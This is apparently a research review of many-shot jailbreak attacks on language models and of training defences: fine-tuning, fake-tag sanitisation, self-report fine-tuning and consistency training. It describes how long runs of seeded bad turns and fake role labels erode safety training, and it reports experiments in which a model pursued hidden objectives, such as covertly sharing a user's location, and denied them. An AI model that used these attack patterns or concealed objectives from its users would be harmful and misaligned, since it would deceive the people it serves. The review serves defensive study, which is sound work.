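Reinforcement learning does not have this weakness to the same degree, because it scores the model's own replies. Anil and colleagues took a general mix of training prompts and replaced the usual harmlessness portion with many-shot attacks of up to 10 shots. They began with a smaller Claude 2.0 model, which they had identified as Claude Instant in their April 2024 preprint, before it had been through reinforcement learning. The attacks could still succeed on such a model, so it would produce harmful replies for the preference model to penalise.

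Over 200 steps of training, the intercept for harmful replies rose and the exponent again did not fall. Increasing the attacks' share of the prompts, up to 50%, made no qualitative difference.

Supervised fine-tuning had made good replies more likely, but reinforcement learning raised their NLL, meaning that the model became less likely to produce the particular good replies used in the test. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model was developing its own way of answering, partly because the training mix also contained general examples of helpfulness, and so moved away from the wording of the reference replies. That is plausible, and it would not mean that the model behaved any worse.

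If a change of style can make a good reference reply less likely, it can do the same to the harmful replies, which were also fixed texts written by another model. Some of the rise in the intercept may therefore reflect new wording instead of better behaviour. The plots suggest that the harmful replies shifted more than the good ones, so style probably does not account for the whole rise. Sampling replies from the trained model and counting the harmful ones would have shown how much its behaviour had improved.

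Penalties also become rare as training succeeds. The finished Claude 2.0 almost never gave a harmful reply at 8 shots, though it often did at 128. Once a model reaches that level, training on prompts of 10 shots or fewer will seldom produce a reply to penalise, even if a longer prompt would still elicit a harmful one. Training on longer attacks would supply many more failures to learn from, which is a reason to try it, but these experiments give no evidence on whether it would work.

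### Whether the result holds at every length

Anil and colleagues concluded that none of their training methods gave lasting protection against the jailbreak. In the post accompanying the paper, they wrote that fine-tuning had "merely delayed the jailbreak" and that harmful outputs eventually appeared.

The published curves for the models trained on seeded conversations show the NLL of fixed replies on prompts of up to about 30 shots, or perhaps 10,000 tokens. They do not show the models producing harmful outputs. Claude 2.0 as released did fail at 128 and 205 shots, but it had been through ordinary training. The claim that the models trained on seeded conversations would also fail at long lengths is an extrapolation from the slope of their curves.

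How safe that extrapolation is depends partly on K, the floor. Anil and colleagues name two ways to a real solution, raising K and lowering the exponent. They report that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning changed K significantly, but 30 shots is a short range for estimating a floor. The two invented curves below differ by less than 1% throughout the tested range, although the first has no floor and the second levels off at 200.

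| Shots | NLL with C = 310, α = 0.05, K = 0 | NLL with C = 110, α = 0.17, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 310 |
| 4 | 289 | 287 |
| 10 | 276 | 274 |
| 30 | 262 | 262 |
| 1,000 | 219 | 234 |
| 1,000,000 | 155 | 211 |

The paper plots these results without error bars or fitted exponents. Anil and colleagues justify leaving out error bars by saying they were looking for broad trends across several datasets. That is reasonable for the claim that harmful examples kept working up to 30 shots, which the plots support well, but less so for a claim about K, where a difference of 1% can decide whether the curve has a floor.

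The 10-shot limit on training can't be the whole explanation, though it may have kept the model from learning what to do with 100 shots. If the model had learned to ignore bad examples at the lengths it trained on and had only failed to generalize to longer ones, the curve would be flat up to about 10 shots and then fall. Anil and colleagues describe no such bend, and they report a largely unchanged exponent over a range that includes the training lengths.

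Training on short attacks has protected models against longer ones in work on suffix attacks, in which the attacker adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) gives theoretical and experimental support for the claim that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against a suffix of length M. If the same rule applied to shots, with a constant near one, training on 10 shots would cover attacks of about 100. It may not apply, because extra suffix tokens give the attacker more freedom to search for a string that works, while extra shots give the model more evidence about how the assistant behaves. The suffix experiments also measured attack success rate, which can fall a long way when only the intercept rises.

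The amount of training might matter more than the length of the prompts. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may use too little computation for assistant training compared with the original training on raw text. Anil and colleagues' supervised runs are some evidence against this, since the exponent stayed largely unchanged when training increased eightfold, from 134 million to 1,073 million tokens. The evidence isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning shifted the prior in Arora and colleagues' small networks only past a threshold, and Anil and colleagues' runs may not have reached a similar one.

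The theorem of Wolf and colleagues about long enough prompts fits what Anil and colleagues saw, but it applies only to behaviour that training has weakened without removing. Only experiments can show whether a particular kind of training removes that behaviour.

The models are also old. Claude 2.0 dates from 2023, and some newer models respond quite differently to long runs of bad examples. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved worse after two examples of risky financial advice than after sixty-four. This shows that bad behaviour in a large model need not rise steadily with every added example, although the tests did not measure the same exponent and nobody outside Google knows what training produced the result.

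Anil and colleagues wrote that a qualitatively different training pipeline might still work, though they expected it to be hard to build one without unintended damage. In the same study, a warning placed around the prompt worked far better than training. Two years later, the mechanism that a new pipeline would have to change was still unexplained, according to *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026).

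The experiments are therefore good evidence that training on recovery turns after at most 10 seeded examples raised the intercept without changing the exponent in models of that generation. They are weaker evidence about training in general. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a different model on conversations of up to 65 shots flattened the slope substantially.

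## Can fine-tuning flatten the curve, and why do the two main studies disagree?

Ackerman and Panickssery found that training on about 4,000 conversations could make a model's bad replies depend much less on the number of bad examples before them. In the study by Anil and colleagues, similar training left the exponent almost unchanged. Both studies measured insults and answers to harmful requests, not lies told to the user.

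### The training set

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They built their attack conversations from a public collection of harmful requests, which they call Harmful1, and from insults used by Anil and colleagues. Each conversation contained a series of questions with bad answers, followed by a target question with a good answer. The good answer was a refusal after harmful examples and an ordinary polite reply after insults.

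The conversations had 8 to 49 seeded examples for harmful requests and 8 to 65 for insults. At most 49 harmful-request examples would reliably fit into 8,192 tokens, which Ackerman and Panickssery give as the model's context window. They made 24 conversations at each length. If they used every length in the range, they made about 2,400 attack conversations, or 60% of the training set. The rest were ordinary chats about science and everyday matters, up to 40 exchanges long, and number-sequence puzzles meant to preserve the model's ability to learn from harmless examples.

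Half of the attacks put the bad turns under the real assistant tags. The other half imitated an attacker who faces input sanitisation, where the company running the model removes the special tags that mark who is speaking from any text a user submits. The attacker then has to write the whole made-up dialogue inside one user message, with improvised labels such as "(Assistant)". Ackerman and Panickssery randomly generated many different fake tags, and in some conversations the tags changed from turn to turn.

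Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model to imitate only the recovery turn at the end of each attack, with the seeded turns as context. They updated all the model's weights at a low learning rate, in a single pass through the data. No conversation was longer than 8,192 tokens, so the whole set held at most 33 million tokens. That is about a quarter of what Anil and colleagues had used by their first supervised checkpoint, so more training can't explain the better result.

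### Flatter curves and better replies

Ackerman and Panickssery measured the curve from 0 to 48 shots in steps of two, with 100 target questions. Each longer prompt added examples to the shorter one. They tested on unseen examples from the two training sources and on two other collections of harmful requests, Harmful2 and Harmful3, which they had kept out of training.

On all four test sets, the untuned model's NLL on the bad reply fell as shots were added to the context. Forcing the attacker to use fake tags made it fall significantly more slowly. Fine-tuning flattened the curve more, often completely. Combining the two worked best because it also raised the NLL at every length.

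Fine-tuning can flatten the line on logarithmic axes even if the model still learns from the examples. Suppose the NLL of a bad reply falls from 2 to 1 over the tested range, and fine-tuning adds 3 to every value because the model now words things differently. The NLL then falls from 5 to 4. The absolute drop is the same, but it is now 20% instead of 50%, so the fitted line looks much flatter. In the power law, the floor K has risen, which doesn't make users safer if the rise comes only from wording.

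Ackerman and Panickssery guarded against this by having the models write replies, always choosing the most probable next token. Two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, then judged whether each reply was appropriate by the usual standards of safety training. The table gives the percentage of appropriate replies at the longest attack on each set (48 shots, or apparently 28 for Harmful3), with a range where the judges differed.

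| Test set | Real tags, untuned | Real tags, fine-tuned | Fake tags, untuned | Fake tags, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 54–56 | 98 | 99 | 97–98 |
| Harmful2 | 71 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful3 | 78–79 | 96 | 100 | 99–100 |
| Insults | 3–4 | 97–100 | 27–46 | 98–99 |

The most striking result is for insults. With an empty context, the untuned model answered politely 98% of the time. Four insulting examples cut that to 58%, and 48 cut it to 3 or 4%. The fine-tuned model stayed between 97% and 100% throughout, so the number of examples barely affected its behaviour as well as its NLL. This held even with four examples, fewer than in any training conversation. But with only 100 questions per condition, the test could easily miss a rise of two or three percentage points in the rate of insults.

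The gains on Harmful2 and Harmful3 show that the model hadn't simply memorised one collection, but the transfer is modest because both training and testing used harmful requests. One Harmful3 request was for an email persuading a named man to click on a link. The untuned model wrote a phishing message with a false warning about his account, and the fine-tuned model refused. Here too, the deception was aimed at a third party, not the user.

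Fake tags alone stopped the harmful requests at 48 shots but not the insults. At four shots they made no clear difference to the insults. The untuned model replied appropriately 49% of the time according to one judge and 60% according to the other, compared with 58% with real tags. The questions may explain why the two tests differ. A harmful request is still recognisably harmful inside one long user message, but every question in the insult test is innocent, so the model can react only to the assistant's manner. A lying prefix resembles the insult test in this respect, which suggests that sanitisation would do less against lies than the results for harmful requests imply.

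Sanitisation also has no effect when a model actually wrote the false turns. If a model has told a customer that her phone is waterproof when it isn't, or a company has switched models halfway through a project, the false turns have real assistant tags and nobody has a reason to remove them. Only training or a check on the content of the turns can help in these cases.

### How long the protection would last

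Ackerman and Panickssery also estimated how many shots it would take for the fine-tuned model to start failing on Harmful1. They first estimated the NLL at which the untuned model starts to fail. That model behaved almost perfectly at 48 shots with fake tags, and about 94% of its replies were appropriate at 4 shots with real tags. They interpolated between these two conditions to get a threshold NLL of about 1.0. They estimated that the fine-tuned model would reach this threshold at about 2⁸ (256) shots, or about 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context window.

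The 1.0 must be a per-token average or a logarithm of the total, because the NLL of a whole harmful answer would be far higher. The projection can be checked in either case, as long as the margin and the slope are in the same unit. At 48 shots the fitted line is about 0.03 above the danger point, and it falls by about 0.011 with each doubling of the shots. The margin therefore lasts about 2.7 doublings, or until roughly 310 shots, which agrees with 256 as closely as the rounded numbers allow. The token count looks a little low, since 310 shots would need about 50,000 tokens if 49 shots nearly fill 8,192.

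So on this test set, fine-tuning made the curve flatter but not flat, and an attacker who added enough shots would eventually succeed. The number of shots needed is hard to estimate because it depends on dividing a small margin by a small slope, so a small error in either changes the answer a lot. If the true slope were 0.02 per doubling, the margin would run out at about 140 shots. If it were 0.005, the margin would last until about 3,000 shots.

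The danger point is also doubtful. The two judges rated the untuned model's replies to Harmful1 appropriate 96% and 93% of the time at four shots, and 95% and 92% of the time with no examples. The examples therefore did not cause the failures at four shots. The attack must start to work somewhere between 4 and 48 shots, at a lower NLL than the one Ackerman and Panickssery used. If the true danger point is 0.05 lower, the fitted line would reach it only after more than 7,000 shots.

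The projection could also be wrong in the other direction, because it extends a straight line well past the lengths in the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the curve might turn downwards on longer attacks. They think this unlikely, since Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope on larger models as attacks grew into the hundreds of shots. But nobody had trained those models to resist attacks up to a certain length. A model trained to ignore up to 65 insults may have learned a general rule, or one that fails soon after 65, and we can't tell which from a constant slope in other models.

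The short window did not have to be a limit. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports attacks of up to 256 shots on the same Llama model, without any special training. Between 32 and 256 shots, harmful replies were most frequent at 64. Extra examples past that point may therefore add little on this model, and a projection from the NLL alone could overstate the danger. Testing the fine-tuned model at 256 shots would have been more informative than any extrapolation.

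### What the training cost

A model could resist bad histories by refusing everything or by ignoring its context. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for both. To check for excessive refusals, they sampled 200 requests from OR-Bench that a model should refuse and 200 that only look dangerous. After fine-tuning, the model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and slightly more of the harmful ones, though the second difference could be due to chance. The improvement is a little surprising because the fine-tuning data included hundreds of refusals. The insult conversations may have helped, since they trained the model to answer innocent questions normally even when the context was ugly.

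To check whether the model could still learn from examples, the researchers showed it strings of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by the matching sequence of "odds" and "evens", and gave no instructions. With 1 to 64 examples, the two versions of the model performed almost identically. This result is reassuring but narrow, because the training set included number sequences laid out in much the same way, so the model had already practised the skill. A harder test would have been whether it could still pick up a tone or a character from examples. A novelist who supplies thirty lines of a rude character's dialogue wants the next line to be rude too, but the training on insults discourages something very similar.

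On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to open-ended questions over two turns, the average score fell from 7.85 to 7.73. The fall was larger in the second turn, from 7.45 to 7.12. Both differences could be due to chance.

The clearest drawback of fine-tuning appeared in long, harmless conversations. The judges saw replies from both versions side by side and chose the more appropriate one. After pleasant exchanges, they preferred the untuned model 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model 20% to 23% of the time. In real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, they preferred the untuned model 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model 18% to 22% of the time. Fine-tuning did better in the two sets of long conversations full of refused requests. On one set, the judges preferred the fine-tuned model's refusal about 70% of the time. On the other, only one of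 the two judges showed a significant preference for it.

Ackerman and Panickssery read the replies and attributed the difference to style. When asked how to reduce the risk of diabetes, the untuned model listed lifestyle changes and explained each one, while the fine-tuned model gave much the same advice in two sentences. Its refusals, however, had become more specific and more helpful. They suspect that training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary chats would restore the old style.

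The judges showed no significant preference when they assessed replies one at a time. But the share of Arena replies that GPT-4 rated appropriate fell from 78% to 69%. The confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 3, so the experiment can't rule out a real decline in ordinary conversation. It is also unclear why GPT-4 rated replies inappropriate, because it was instructed to judge only whether a reply went against normal safety training.

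### Training on the bad turns themselves

In a second experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict some of the misbehaving assistant's insulting turns inside the user's message, after it had seen a number of them. This was meant to sharpen the distinction between the fictional assistant, whose bad behaviour the model should be able to predict, and the real assistant, whose behaviour should not depend on what the fictional one does. In the Bayesian sketch, each insult would become strong evidence about the fictional assistant but no evidence about the model's own next reply.

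The method was remarkably effective at flattening the slopes, and the model's replies and general abilities looked good in testing. But Ackerman and Panickssery judged it too dangerous to pursue, because the model might be learning the bad behaviour itself. The model has practised producing harmful text, and there is no guarantee that it will do so only under fake tags. The concern would be at least as serious for lies, since a well-practised lie is harder to notice than an insult.

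They also tried to mark the speakers inside the network, in one approach by using activation steering vectors to signal "this is the user" or "this is you". Small changes had no effect on the attack, and large ones disrupted the model's handling of ordinary context as well. Training the model together with the vectors didn't reliably beat fine-tuning alone. In one version, the model learned to identify perfectly which of a series of random tokens carried the assistant's vector, but this did not make it more resistant to the attack.

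### Four explanations for the disagreement

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the fake tags for their success, writing that without such examples the fine-tuned model doesn't generalise beyond its training set. This could be right. If the labels change between conversations, the model can't tie its good behaviour to a particular format and may have to learn something more general about misbehaving assistants. But Anil and colleagues saw no flattening even at the lengths they had trained on. To explain the difference, fake tags would have to improve learning on familiar attacks as well as on new ones.

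A second possibility is that the longer training conversations made the difference. The untuned model fails more often after long prefixes, and supervised training barely penalises rare failures. After 48 insults, the untuned Llama replied well about 4% of the time, and raising that to 100% would lower the NLL by about 3.2. For Harmful1 at 48 shots, about 55% of replies were already appropriate, so the possible reduction is about 0.6, which is smaller but still substantial. Long prefixes therefore provide a far stronger training signal for changing how the model treats its context. The range covered on the logarithmic axis doesn't explain the difference, since going from 1 to 10 shots is 3.3 doublings and going from 8 to 65 is only 3.0.

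One weakness of this account is that even Anil and colleagues' short conversations may have held plenty of failures to correct. The finished Claude 2.0 gave insulting replies more than half of the time at around 8 shots, and the model they fine-tuned may have been similarly easy to sway on innocent questions. They don't report how often it failed before fine-tuning.

The two studies also differ in whether they tested attacks longer than those in training. Anil and colleagues tested much longer ones, while Ackerman and Panickssery's longest tests, at 48 shots, were no longer than their training conversations. Ackerman and Panickssery's results therefore provide almost no evidence about longer attacks. But this difference, like the fake tags, doesn't explain the lack of flattening at 10 shots and below.

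The last possible explanation is that the studies used different models. In Anil and colleagues' tests on the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples, so a small Llama may have had a shallower slope to flatten. In Arora and colleagues' artificial networks, larger networks also needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved. Both findings suggest that fine-tuning on 4,000 examples might have less effect on a much larger model. However, Anil and colleagues' reinforcement learning run used a smaller Claude model, and its exponent didn't fall either.

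The two studies also disagree about the tags, and model size may be part of the reason. In Anil and colleagues' insult test, changing the role labels moved the intercept but not the slope, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery found that fake tags flattened the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the 8-billion-parameter Llama is partly protected because it is too weak to follow a dialogue with unfamiliar labels, and that a stronger model would gain less from sanitisation and more from fine-tuning. The results for harmful requests fit this explanation better than those for insults, where at four shots the small model followed the fake dialogue about as readily as the real one.

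Prompts with more shots are usually also longer, so the effects of shot count and length are easy to confuse. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) separates them by comparing sets of harmful examples that have different numbers of shots but the same number of tokens. Attack success depended mainly on the number of tokens and rose sharply near 2¹⁷ (about 131,000). The number of shots affected only when the decline in safety began. Ackerman and Panickssery's longest prompts were about 8,000 tokens. If very long contexts weaken a model's safety training for some reason other than learning from examples, a flat curve at that length is not evidence that the model stays safe at 131,000 tokens.

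Longer prefixes and a smaller model seem the more likely causes of the disagreement, because either could produce a difference even at the lengths Anil and colleagues trained on. But the studies also differ in the tags, the data and the developer's earlier training, so we can't tell from the published results which differences are responsible.

### An experiment that would separate them

Four fine-tuning runs on the same Llama model would go a long way. Two would use prefixes of at most 10 shots and two would use prefixes of up to 65. Within each pair, one run would use only real tags and the other would use half real and half fake. Everything else would stay as Ackerman and Panickssery had it, and the tests would run to several hundred shots. The same four runs on a much larger model would then show whether size matters. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

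| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Fake tags | The curve flattens in both runs with fake tags, even with short prefixes |
| Longer prefixes | The curve flattens in both runs with long prefixes, whichever tags they use |
| Testing within the trained range | Every curve is flat up to its longest training prefix and falls after it |
| Small model | Every run flattens the curve on the small model, and few or none do on the large one |

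The causes could also combine. If only the run with both long prefixes and fake tags flattened the curve, neither would be enough alone.

Such an experiment should include prompts padded with harmless text, so that the number of bad examples and the total length can vary separately. It should count bad replies as well as measure the NLL. It would not be expensive, because all four runs on the small model, at 33 million tokens or less each, would together take about as much data as Anil and colleagues had used by their first checkpoint.

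As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the slope result on a larger model. The nearest later evidence is again in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, which compares its own defence with two training methods, MTSA and MUSE. Both fine-tune a model to stay safe in conversations of several turns, MTSA by reinforcement learning and MUSE by direct preference optimisation. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MTSA cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 28%, and MUSE cut it to 25%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they cut it from 39.5% to 16.5% and 14.5% respectively.

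These are real reductions, but they leave far more failures than the 1% to 4% that Ackerman and Panickssery saw on their three harmful sets at the longest attacks. The comparison is rough because the questions and judges differ, but it fits the idea that general safety training on multi-turn conversations helps less than training on the attack itself. MUSE also raised the share of harmless requests that Llama refused, from 9% to 28% on one test and from 8% to 17% on another, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery's training reduced such refusals.

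The comparison gives only one success rate per method, so it can't show whether either method flattened the curve. Even the number of shots is uncertain. The results table gives it as 32, but elsewhere 63.5% is the undefended Llama's peak at 64 shots, and 39.5% is the highest point of Qwen's rise from 22%. Both models are also as small as the one Ackerman and Panickssery used, so the comparison doesn't help answer the question of model size.

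The same four runs could use seeded lies in place of insults, though lies are harder to recognise and count.

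## How are training conversations with lying, flattering or fabricating turns built?

Seeded lies need more care than seeded insults. An insult is easy to recognise, and a good reply can simply answer the next question politely. With lies, the trainer has to know which earlier turns were false, decide whether the recovery turn should mention them, and make sure the model doesn't learn to disown true statements too. Researchers developed most of the relevant methods for other purposes, such as getting a model to admit a secret goal or to ignore a user's mistaken opinion, so their results only partly apply to dishonest prefixes.

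### One example of each kind

The examples of the shop assistant, the flattered poet and the student with fabricated references show what a trainer would have to specify. Both the examples and the scoring rules here are hypothetical.

Suppose the shop's history has three assistant turns, the two false ones about the battery and swimming and a true one saying that the box includes a charger. The customer then asks whether the warranty covers a cracked screen. A grading model can check every claim against the product sheet. A reply earns full reward if it says the screen isn't covered, the battery is sealed and the phone should stay out of the pool. A reply that only gets the warranty right earns part of the reward. One that also retracts the true claim about the charger earns less, because it gives the customer a new false belief.

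No factual source can settle how good the poet's job application is, so the trainer can get a reference answer by showing the same model the application without the earlier poems and praise. If that assessment mentions the misspellings and the missing job, the trainer rewards a reply that also mentions them after the flattering history. The trainer doesn't reward extra harshness, because that might teach the model to make up for past praise by inventing faults. The trainer could also reward an admission that the earlier praise was too generous, but only if the model judges the poems less favorably when it sees them without the earlier conversation.

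In the student's conversation, the trainer can look up the four references in a library catalogue and may find that one is real. The model has no catalogue, so it can't tell which references are real. The rewarded reply advises the student to check all four and doesn't offer a fifth. The model loses reward if it says flatly that all four are fake. It also loses reward if it confidently says the second is genuine, even if that is true, because it would be guessing.

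### Who writes the seeded turns

Anil et al. and Ackerman and Panickssery took their bad turns from other sources, and the models in training would seldom have written such turns themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) instead trained a model to make the errors it would then have to admit. They call the method self-report fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answers a question, correctly or incorrectly, and then honestly says whether its answer was true. GPT-4.1 wrote 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked them. Each question became two conversations, one for each answer. For example, the user asks for the term for the death of cells through injury or disease, and the assistant answers "Necrosis" (right) in one conversation and "Apoptosis"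 (wrong) in the other. The user then asks whether that answer was true, and the assistant says yes in the first conversation and no in the second. The model was trained to imitate both assistant turns. On new questions, it gave false answers 39% of the time, and it was 96% accurate about whether a previous answer was true.

They then tested whether this honesty about small factual errors spread to much more serious matters. In four long tasks, the system prompt gave the model an objective to keep secret. One was to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. Another was to share the user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. The other two were to coax out the user's email address and to send a suspicious link, both while posing as a tutor. Each task ended with questions about what the model had been trying to do.

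When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean it admitted every hidden objective it had and no others. In the control runs, at most 1% of answers were false admissions. Follow-up questions drew out 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. The training generalized less well to questions about harm. F1 scores on two of those questions were only 0.32 and 0.55, partly because booking expensive flights is undesirable but not obviously harmful.

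The fine-tuned model pursued its hidden objectives about as successfully as before. Training had changed how it answered when questioned, but there was no sign of a change in its earlier behavior. This limits how much the method can help with a dishonest prefix, because the shop's customer has no reason to ask whether the answer about swimming was true.

Some of the admissions may also reflect weaker obedience rather than greater honesty. The system prompt had ordered the model to keep quiet, and fine-tuning made it less likely to follow such orders. In a separate test where system and user instructions conflicted, Li and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72% before fine-tuning. They think this contributed to the admissions but doesn't fully explain them.

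In a variation closer to a seeded history, the fine-tuned model answered questions about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced. Its F1 score on the direct question was still 0.90, so the admissions do not depend entirely on the model having written the earlier turns. But when the prompt also supplied an innocent cover story, the share of true details recovered fell on all four tasks. With transcripts the model had written itself, that share held up on three of the four.

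### How many turns, and how long

Self-report fine-tuning uses one earlier answer per conversation. Anil and colleagues used up to 10 seeded examples, and Ackerman and Panickssery used up to 65. Whether short histories are enough matters because long ones are expensive.

The most direct evidence comes from adversarial training on suffix attacks. In each round, an algorithm searches for an input that makes the current model misbehave, and the model then trains on the good reply to that input. The search is slow when it has to try actual tokens. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, training Llama-3-8B took 9.7 hours with suffixes of 5 tokens, 13.1 hours with 20 and 20.2 hours with 50. Across the five models tested, training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. All these attacks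 sought answers to harmful requests.

The theorem behind the square-root rule is closer to a dishonest history than the experiments are. It concerns a simplified transformer that sees N correct examples of a numerical task, followed by M examples whose inputs an attacker has altered. M therefore counts examples, much as shots do. The part of the error bound that depends on the attack grows in proportion to

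N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

If the number of altered examples doubles in training and quadruples in the test, this term stays the same. But the theorem assumes that altered examples outnumber correct ones by at most some fixed factor, so it fits a long conversation with a few scattered lies better than a history made up entirely of lies, which breaks the assumption.

The square-root pattern held on all five models when the test used the same attack as the training, but only on some of them for two other suffix attacks. Longer training suffixes gave no steady benefit against an attack in which a second model rewords the harmful request. Training lowered that attack's success rate against Vicuna-7B from 84% to between 42% and 55%, with no clear trend by length. Similarly, training on more turns of one kind of lie might help against longer histories of that kind but do little against other kinds.

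A seeded history needs no search, since another model can write the lies in advance, but processing a long history takes a lot of compute. If each of Ackerman and Panickssery's 4,000 conversations were about 131,000 tokens long, the length at which *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* reported a sharp rise in attack success, the training set would contain about 520 million tokens instead of at most 33 million. Each conversation would also need more memory.

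Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a training method that is much faster than searching through tokens. It shifts the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, without changing the words themselves. Gradient steps find a shift that makes the harmful reply more likely, and the model then learns to prefer the safe reply despite the shift. Fu and Wang prove, again for simplified transformers, that larger shifts in training give a better guarantee against token attacks. They also add a penalty that keeps the embedding matrix from stretching some directions much more than others. On six language models and six jailbreak attacks, adding the penalty gave a better balance between safety and usefulness than the method without it.

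A trainer could try extending Fu and Wang's method to dishonest prefixes by writing one lying history and shifting its embeddings instead of writing hundreds of variants. The trainer would still need long histories, because the method addresses how to find an attack, not how long it is.

Length still matters for larger models. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 without any defence complied with more harmful requests as the number of shots rose, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. A reasonable plan would be to train mostly on short lying histories, mix in some long ones, and test on histories several times longer than any in training, though none of these experiments has tried this with lies.

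### Which tokens carry loss

Loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and the trainer chooses which tokens count towards it. Ackerman and Panickssery's main method computed loss only on the recovery turn, whereas self-report fine-tuning computes it on both assistant turns, including the false answers.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the loss from the first turn. The false answers were then ordinary seeded turns, and the model learned only to admit them. Detection of hidden objectives dropped sharply on two of the four tasks, and follow-up questions recovered no details on any task. This seems to be evidence against using the usual method, seeded turns followed by a recovery turn, to make a model more honest in general.

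The likely reason is that the model had little to learn. GPT-4.1 was already about 99% accurate at saying whether an easy answer in its context was true. When Li and colleagues trained it only to give false answers, without the follow-up question, its accuracy about its own answers fell to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. This training had made the model worse at admitting false answers, so the admissions in the full dataset had this decline to correct. Li and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

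Ackerman and Panickssery's insult results fit this account. Computing loss only on the recovery turn was enough in those experiments, where the untuned model had been failing badly. Whether the model is trained to produce the bad turns may matter less than whether it still goes wrong after reading them. If so, a trainer should first run the untrained model on each lying history and keep the histories after which it lies again.

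One compromise is to make the lies more like something the model would write, without training it to write them. In one variant, Li and colleagues computed the loss only on the admission but added a system prompt telling the model to give a false answer. This partly restored generalization to hidden objectives. Training on the false answers also caused the drop in obedience to system prompts, so this variant may be the safer starting point for histories that contain lies, though it gives up some of the benefit.

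System prompts in the training data can also make honesty training less effective. When the prompt told the model to admit factual errors, the trained model revealed no details of its hidden objective on two tasks. A prompt describing a broadly honest character increased the details revealed on two of the four tasks. One possible explanation is that a narrow instruction teaches the model to follow that instruction, so training does less to make it honest when the instruction is absent.

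### Correcting the record or only answering honestly

After the lies about the battery and the pool, the model can use the recovery turn to answer only the warranty question, or it can go back and correct the lies. The shop's customer needs to know both that the earlier answers were wrong and what the right answers are. In self-report fine-tuning, the model admits that its previous answer was wrong but doesn't give the right one. Other methods reward the right answer without any mention of the wrong one.

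What the model says about earlier turns in the recovery turn should match what it has reason to believe. Li and colleagues showed this with expert-level questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. When the training data labelled answers by the facts, the model learned to call an answer it firmly held false, and this largely stopped honesty from spreading to hidden objectives. Labelling answers by what the model believed, even though the belief was mistaken, restored much of that spread. For the student's references, this favours a recovery turn in which the model admits doubt over one in which it states which articles are real. In the shop example, the sheet is in the context, so the model can give a correction that is both factual and honest.

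Reinforcement learning adds another risk, because the program that scores replies may give a correct reply a low score if it doesn't fit the lies before it. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on reward models for agents, includes a test for this that pairs a fluent but useless next step after a clean history with the correct next step after a contaminated one. A trainer could build similar pairs from histories that contain lies and use them to check the scorer before training.

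Consistency training avoids writing recovery turns by hand. It pairs a clean prompt that the model answers well with a wrapped version that adds something misleading. In output matching, the model answers the clean prompt, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. Activation matching needs no target reply, because it trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt to resemble those it had on the clean one, at the final tokens that both prompts share.

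Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried both on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The misleading addition was a user's stated preference for a wrong multiple-choice answer in the sycophancy data, and a jailbreak such as a role-play in the harmful-request data. They kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered inside the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The sycophancy and jailbreak results come from separate training runs. The table shows percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

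| Measure | Before | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Correct on general-knowledge questions, sycophancy run | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, ClearHarm | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded, WildguardTest | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
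| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

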